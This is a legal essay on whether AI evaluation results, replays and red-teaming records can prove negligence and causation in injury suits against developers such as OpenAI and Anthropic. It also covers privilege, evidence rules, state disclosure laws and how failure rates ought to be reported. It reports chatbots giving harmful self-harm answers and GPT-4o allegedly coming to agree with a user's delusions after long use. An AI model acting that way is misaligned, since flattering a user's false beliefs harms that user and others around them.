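The replays take place after the injury, so they don't show what the developer knew before it. They are also limited evidence of carelessness. A 20% failure rate in this conversation shows that the failure was not a fluke, but the developer could not have tested every possible conversation in advance. The tester could reword the user's messages to see how general the problem is. If the model still fails about 20% of the time, ordinary testing would probably have revealed the weakness. If it almost never fails, the original wording may have triggered a flaw that a careful developer could easily have missed.

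### Whether replays are bare statistics

A critic could say that the 200 replays are just another group of answers that doesn't include the one that injured someone. The 95% figure also fails the sensitivity test described earlier, because the replays would have produced the same failure rates of 20% and 1% even if the safeguard would have missed the harmful answer.

The other view is that replays reveal a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even when nobody hits it, and an engineer can learn how fragile a broken window was by testing identical panes. Similarly, the model tended to answer this conversation harmfully before it gave the answer in the transcript. On Thomson's causal account, the replays are individualized evidence of that tendency, because the same weakness explains both the 40 harmful answers in the test and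 the one that reached the user.

The objection that bare statistics treat an event as a random draw is also weaker here. The bus calculation assumes that the bus in the accident was picked at random from all the buses on the route, which is false. A language model does sample its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the conversation, so the replay rate estimates the probability of the disputed answer given that conversation.

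The theories still differ on the last step, whether the safeguard would have stopped this answer. Smith's account of normal support is unfavorable to the claimant, because even with the safeguard the model sometimes gives a harmful answer by chance, which needs no further explanation. Under the relevant-alternatives account, a civil court might treat a 1% chance of failure as too remote to matter. Thomson would probably accept the replays as evidence that a weakness caused the answer, but the claimant would still need to connect that weakness to the missing safeguard. The second set of replays, where only the safeguard changes, provides much of the evidence for that connection.

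Replay evidence therefore deserves more weight than a general failure rate, even if it does not satisfy every theory. It most resembles the evidence in the Pinto case, where the jury could compare a safer fuel tank with the actual crash. Also, if certainty about a random process were required, almost every claim of this kind would fail, however much the safeguard reduced the risk.

### Retired models, changed settings and long histories

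A replay's reliability depends on how closely it reproduces the original conditions. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, two months before she sued. OpenAI may still be able to run the model, since a model retired from public use isn't necessarily deleted. But GPT-4o went through several versions, and a replay on the last one might not show how the model behaved in August 2025.

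The system prompt and the randomness setting also have to match the originals. Anthropic's results suggest that leaving out the system prompt could greatly exaggerate the danger. The randomness setting matters much more for a single conversation than for an average over many prompts.

A response is harder to reproduce when it follows a long history with a chatbot. Doe's former boyfriend wrote that ChatGPT used to disagree with him about his health, and that it changed after "thousands of hours" of his input. GPT-4o might therefore give a sensible answer if a tester asked it his last question without that history. The tester would need the earlier messages and anything saved by the memory feature, which carries information between conversations.

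Even with a complete history, the tester must choose where to start the replay. If the tester replays only the final answer, the model continues a conversation in which it has already made many mistakes. A safeguard might have corrected the first mistake and prevented the rest, so this method could understate the safeguard's value. If the tester starts at the beginning, the model's new answers will differ from the originals, and the user's recorded messages will soon stop making sense as replies. The tester could simulate the user instead, but the result would then depend partly on how realistic the simulation was.

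Courts can solve some of these problems by ordering a developer to produce its records. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* reports that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a separate case brought by news organizations. Such an order doesn't help if the logs no longer exist. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that Doe asked for an order requiring OpenAI to preserve the complete chat logs, and that her lawyers said the company had agreed only to suspend the account.

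### Who should bear the loss when records are missing

Normally, a claimant who can't prove an element of the claim loses. That rule is harsh when only the developer could have kept the evidence, and it gives the developer a reason to delete that evidence. Suppose 100 people sue, and complete records would prove 40 of the claims and disprove the other 60. A developer that keeps its records pays 40 awards. If claimants lose whenever records are missing, a developer that deletes everything pays nothing. If the developer has to disprove each claim instead, it pays 100 awards after deleting everything, so it has a strong reason to keep its records.

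A rule that always punished missing records would push developers to store every conversation indefinitely, including very private ones. Users may have good reasons for wanting their conversations deleted, and most users will never be involved in a lawsuit. Keeping old models working also costs money. A developer does not deserve to pay for an injury it may not have caused if it followed a reasonable deletion schedule and had no sign that the conversation had led to harm.

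A fairer rule would put the burden on the developer once it has a reason to keep the records. In Doe's case, OpenAI allegedly had such a reason by August 2025, when it banned the man's account, and a stronger one in November, when Doe complained. If OpenAI had then deleted his conversations or the only copy of the model he used, a court could reasonably presume that the lost evidence would have supported her claims about what ChatGPT told him, and let OpenAI try to show otherwise. Courts already allow similar inferences against parties that destroy evidence they had a duty to preserve.

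Any presumption based on missing records should cover only what those records could have shown. A lost transcript might justify presuming that the model gave the harmful answer, and a deleted model might justify presuming that a replay would have favored the claimant. Neither loss would show that OpenAI was careless when it released GPT-4o, since the evidence about that decision is in other files.

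## How evaluations should be reported, and what reporting does to liability

When a measured failure rate helps to prove that a developer knew of a danger, developers have a reason to test less or publish fewer results. The Raine family, for example, could quote a 73.5% score in their complaint only because OpenAI had built its harder self-harm test.

### The incentive not to measure

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, lawyers who advise AI companies, note in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that good red-teaming leaves a considerable paper trail. A company has less reason to create one if its opponents could later use it to show that the company knew of a flaw. The riskiest record may be of a problem that the company found and chose not to fix. The security consultant Kip Boyle warned in TechTarget, a technology news site, that such a record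 could become a smoking gun.

Safeguards can create the same kind of evidence. In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers accuse Anthropic of helping users of its Claude models infringe copyright in song lyrics. Anthropic argued that the publishers had not alleged its knowledge of any specific infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the court let the claim proceed because the publishers alleged that Anthropic's guardrails analyzed prompts and outputs and so alerted the company to the lyrics. The court decided only that the complaint was adequate. But the publishers would have found it harder to allege knowledge against a company with no guardrails.

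In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies so heavily on developers themselves to discover the risks.

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $10 million in injuries and cost $1 million to fix. If developers were liable only for dangers they actually knew about, a developer that skipped the test would pay nothing. One that ran the test and fixed any flaw would pay $100,000 for the test and an average of $200,000 for repairs, or $300,000 in total. Developers would therefore save money by skipping the test, even though testing and fixing any flaw would prevent an average of $2 million in injuries.

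### A duty to test

Negligence law removes much of this advantage, because skipping a test that a reasonable developer would have run is careless. The developer in the example would then face an average of $2 million in damages for skipping the test, far more than the $300,000 it would spend on testing and repairs. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) argues that liability should focus less on AI systems and more on the people who design, test and maintain them. Under that approach, developers can be criticized for choosing not to test, just as they can for ignoring a bad result.

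Testing can also protect a developer from liability. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema essay in favor of making AI companies pay for all the harm they cause, argues that current law is too lenient. Under that law, it argues, a company that does the standard red-teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable if someone later jailbreaks its model. A developer that runs no tests does not have that defense.

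A duty to test has two weaknesses. The claimant must prove what the missing test would have found, which is difficult if the developer no longer has the model. Skipping the test is also still cheaper in the example if injured people can expect to recover less than 15% of their losses, since 15% of $2 million is $300,000.

The duty is also clearest for tests that other developers already run. A company that invents a test for a new danger, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance, learns something its competitors can still say they didn't know. A court could decide that the whole industry should have tested for a danger, as in The T.J. Hooper, but that is harder to argue when nobody has measured it. Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with such novel and poorly understood risks, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to check that developers are investigating them properly.

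He also proposes changing negligence law. If a model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Claimants would then depend less on a developer's test records, so a developer would gain less by not having any.

### Repairs and tests after an injury

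The law already deals with a similar problem with repairs, since a company might leave a danger in place if it feared that a jury would treat fixing it as an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore prevents a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule covers measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur", as quoted in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*. Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses* includes warnings, safety precautions, repairs and design changes among these measures. Retraining a model or adding a filter after someone's injury would fit that description.

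The rule has exceptions. A claimant can use the later measure to contradict a witness, or to show that the precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. If a developer tells the jury that no safer model was possible, the claimant can point to the safer model it released two months later. The developer can avoid this by conceding feasibility, but that establishes part of what the claimant must prove.

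According to a 1997 committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the injury. It therefore covers OpenAI's update of October 3, 2025 in a case about an injury in September 2025. It does not stop someone injured in 2026 from using the same update to show what OpenAI could achieve.

Developers also update their models every few weeks, often before they hear about an injury. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines whether claimants should be allowed to use as evidence changes that a company made without knowing that anyone had been hurt. The wording of the federal rule seems to cover these changes, but the reason for the rule is weaker here, because a company that doesn't know about an injury can't be worried about confessing to it.

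State courts have their own rules, so section 1151 of California's Evidence Code applies in the San Francisco cases. The Supreme Court of California held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that section 1151 does not cover strict product liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could therefore use OpenAI's later changes to prove a defect, but not to prove negligence. In Texas, Rule 407 of the Rules of Evidence allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be used to prove the defect, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they tell customers.

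An evaluation run after an incident probably doesn't count as a repair, because it measures the model without changing it and would not have made the injury less likely unless someone acted on the result. In Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of tests a manufacturer ran after a crash, on similar grounds. A developer could reply that testing is the first step of any repair, and that companies will investigate fewer accidents if claimants can use the findings. That is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but it doesn't fit the current wording well.

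Many evaluations compare an old version with a new one. The old version's score is a test result, which a claimant can probably use. The new version's score is evidence of the repair, so the rule may exclude it as proof of negligence. The rule does not apply to a replay in which the claimant's own expert adds a safeguard, because the developer has not changed its product. The rule therefore protects a developer's repairs more than its testing.

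### Privilege and selective disclosure

A developer can try to keep test results out of court by having lawyers direct the tests. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications whose purpose is legal advice. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on whether the privilege covers red-teaming of AI models. They thought it probably would if lawyers directed the tests in order to advise on compliance with particular laws, but that a developer would find it harder to claim for general performance testing. They suggest using separate teams for legal and business testing, as the retailer Target did when it investigated a data breach.

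The argument for privilege is that a company will look harder for its worst failures if it can discuss them frankly with its lawyers. Eichen and colleagues also point out that privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. A claimant's lawyers can still question employees about what the model does, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report.

Lawyers who have never seen a privileged report may not know what to ask. Privilege also discourages publication. A company that discloses part or even a summary of a report may lose protection for the rest, so Eichen and colleagues advise disclosing little or nothing to regulators or the public. That may be good advice for a client, but if every developer followed it, system cards would contain very little.

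A later ruling in Concord v. Anthropic offers a partial solution. The publishers' investigators had tried to make Claude reproduce song lyrics, and Anthropic wanted to see the attempts that failed. In December 2025 the court ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt and output their investigators and client witnesses had produced since the suit began, "negative as well as positive", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). The court reasoned that because the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was entitled to the denominator, meaning the full set of attempts.

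*Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) explains that, under the order, prompts the lawyers wrote stayed protected if no testifying witness used them. For tests before the suit, the publishers had to reveal the ratio of successes to failures but not the prompts, as eDiscovery Today (2026) reports. An order from the previous month, described in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), required the publishers to state, for part of the evidence, how many prompts they had sent, how many produced lyrics, and how many triggered Claude's guardrails or otherwise failed.

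The same reasoning should apply when the developer ran the tests. If it wants to show a jury that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, it should have to produce the other 1% and any tests with worse results. Cox and Dabdoub advise companies not to build a case around AI testing unless they can defend the completeness of their records. But the ruling doesn't help a claimant whose opponent ran privileged tests and never relies on them.

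### Safe harbors

A safe harbor would protect developers from liability if they met certain conditions, such as publishing their results. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would protect a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report when it released the model, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would not affect a suit over one person's death, because it would cover only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention.

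Supporters of such a bill can say that it keeps developers from being punished for being open. But this one requires only a summary of the test results, so a developer could qualify for protection with a vague report, and people hurt by ordinary carelessness would have no claim. It also might not encourage the developers with the most to disclose, because publishing an alarming result and releasing the model anyway could be evidence of recklessness, which would end the protection.

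A narrower safe harbor, modeled on Rule 407's treatment of repairs, could bar claimants from using a bad test result to prove negligence if the developer fixed the problem within, say, 60 days. This would reward developers for both finding and fixing the flaw. But anyone injured during those 60 days would lose some of the best evidence of what the developer knew.

### What the disclosure laws require

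Three states require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information about them. The dates and penalties below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
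| Summaries of catastrophic-risk results | Required | Required | Required, in machine-readable form |
| Failure rates | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide the summaries, which describe their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The California law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) does not specify any test, sample size or rate. Nor do the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested for a risk and found the risk below its threshold.

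The laws also define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide falls outside that definition. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's self-harm scores. The Illinois auditor will check whether the company complied with the law, which is different from checking whether a published failure rate is accurate.

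An injured person can't sue simply because a developer broke the New York or Illinois law, since both state that they create no private right of action. California's law also leaves penalties to the state's attorney general, but it has no comparable statement, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

None of the three laws, however, forbids using a disclosure as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit, and each preserves existing rights and remedies. If a developer's report described a danger before the claimant's injury, the report could help prove that the developer had notice of it. Complying with the disclosure law would not excuse the developer from taking reasonable care.

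The laws may also help claimants by preserving evidence. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a court could order them to produce it. Reports of safety incidents to state agencies are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption probably doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own records.

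### What a report should contain

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier work, found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, in what they tested, in how testers carried them out and in what decisions followed. To support a conclusion about one incident, a report needs to include:

- Who the simulated users were. Microsoft's testers imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative* (2025).
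- How many attempts the testers made at each request, with the result for each request as well as the average.
- How often the judge was wrong in each direction, for each version of the model.
- The number of requests and the statistical uncertainty.
- Separate results for each category of harm and for short and long conversations.
- The exact model version, system prompt and settings, and whether the developer has kept a copy for replays.
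- The date of the test and the date on which the people who decided on the release saw the result.
- The failure rate with and without each available safeguard, and how many harmless requests each safeguard blocked, which is part of its cost.

A confidence interval can make a result look more certain than it is. If testers write 100 prompts by rewording ten scenarios, and the model tends to fail on every version of a scenario or on none, the 100 prompts contain little more information than ten would. The report should therefore also give the number of scenarios.

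Having people check the judge on a small sample isn't enough when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none in a sample of 300. If that judge then reported a 1% failure rate, almost all of the failures could be false alarms. A better check is for people to read every answer the judge flagged, along with a sample of the others to look for failures it missed.

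A report on a safeguard should compare the results for each request with and without it, because the two overall rates can't show whether the safeguard caused new failures while preventing others. Testers would have to run each request several times to allow for chance.

Developers also have more reason to avoid this comparison than any other. If a developer measures how many failures a safeguard prevents and then leaves the safeguard out, it has created much of the claimant's evidence of both carelessness and causation. It would therefore make sense for the law to require the comparison from every large developer. Developers need not publish the prompts, which could help attackers or end up in a model's training data, as long as auditors and courts can see them.

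### Rewriting a vague claim

A developer might write that "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests". Even the word "refuses" is unclear, because a model can discourage a dangerous act and then explain how to do it. A more useful sentence, with invented figures, would be:

> On March 3, 2026, version 4.1, running without product filters, gave harmful answers to 5 of 1,900 single requests for help with self-harm or violence (0.3%) and to 15 of 100 such requests made late in long conversations (15%). A simulated user who was not trying to defeat the safeguards sent each request once. These results do not show how often the released product fails or why it gave any particular answer.

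A developer whose model handled 1,980 of 2,000 requests safely could report a 99% safe rate. Reporting single requests and long conversations separately would also show that most of the failures came from a small group of long conversations. The developer should add the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates, which are about 0.1% to 0.6% for single requests and 9% to 24% for long conversations if the requests are independent.

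It should also repeat the test with the filters on. Suppose the failures in long conversations fall from 15 to six out of 100 requests. A claimant hurt in a long conversation on a service that had carelessly left out the filters could argue that the filters would have prevented 60% of such failures. But if the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 1% to 84%. The developer could fairly answer that 100 requests were too few to show that the filters would probably have helped.
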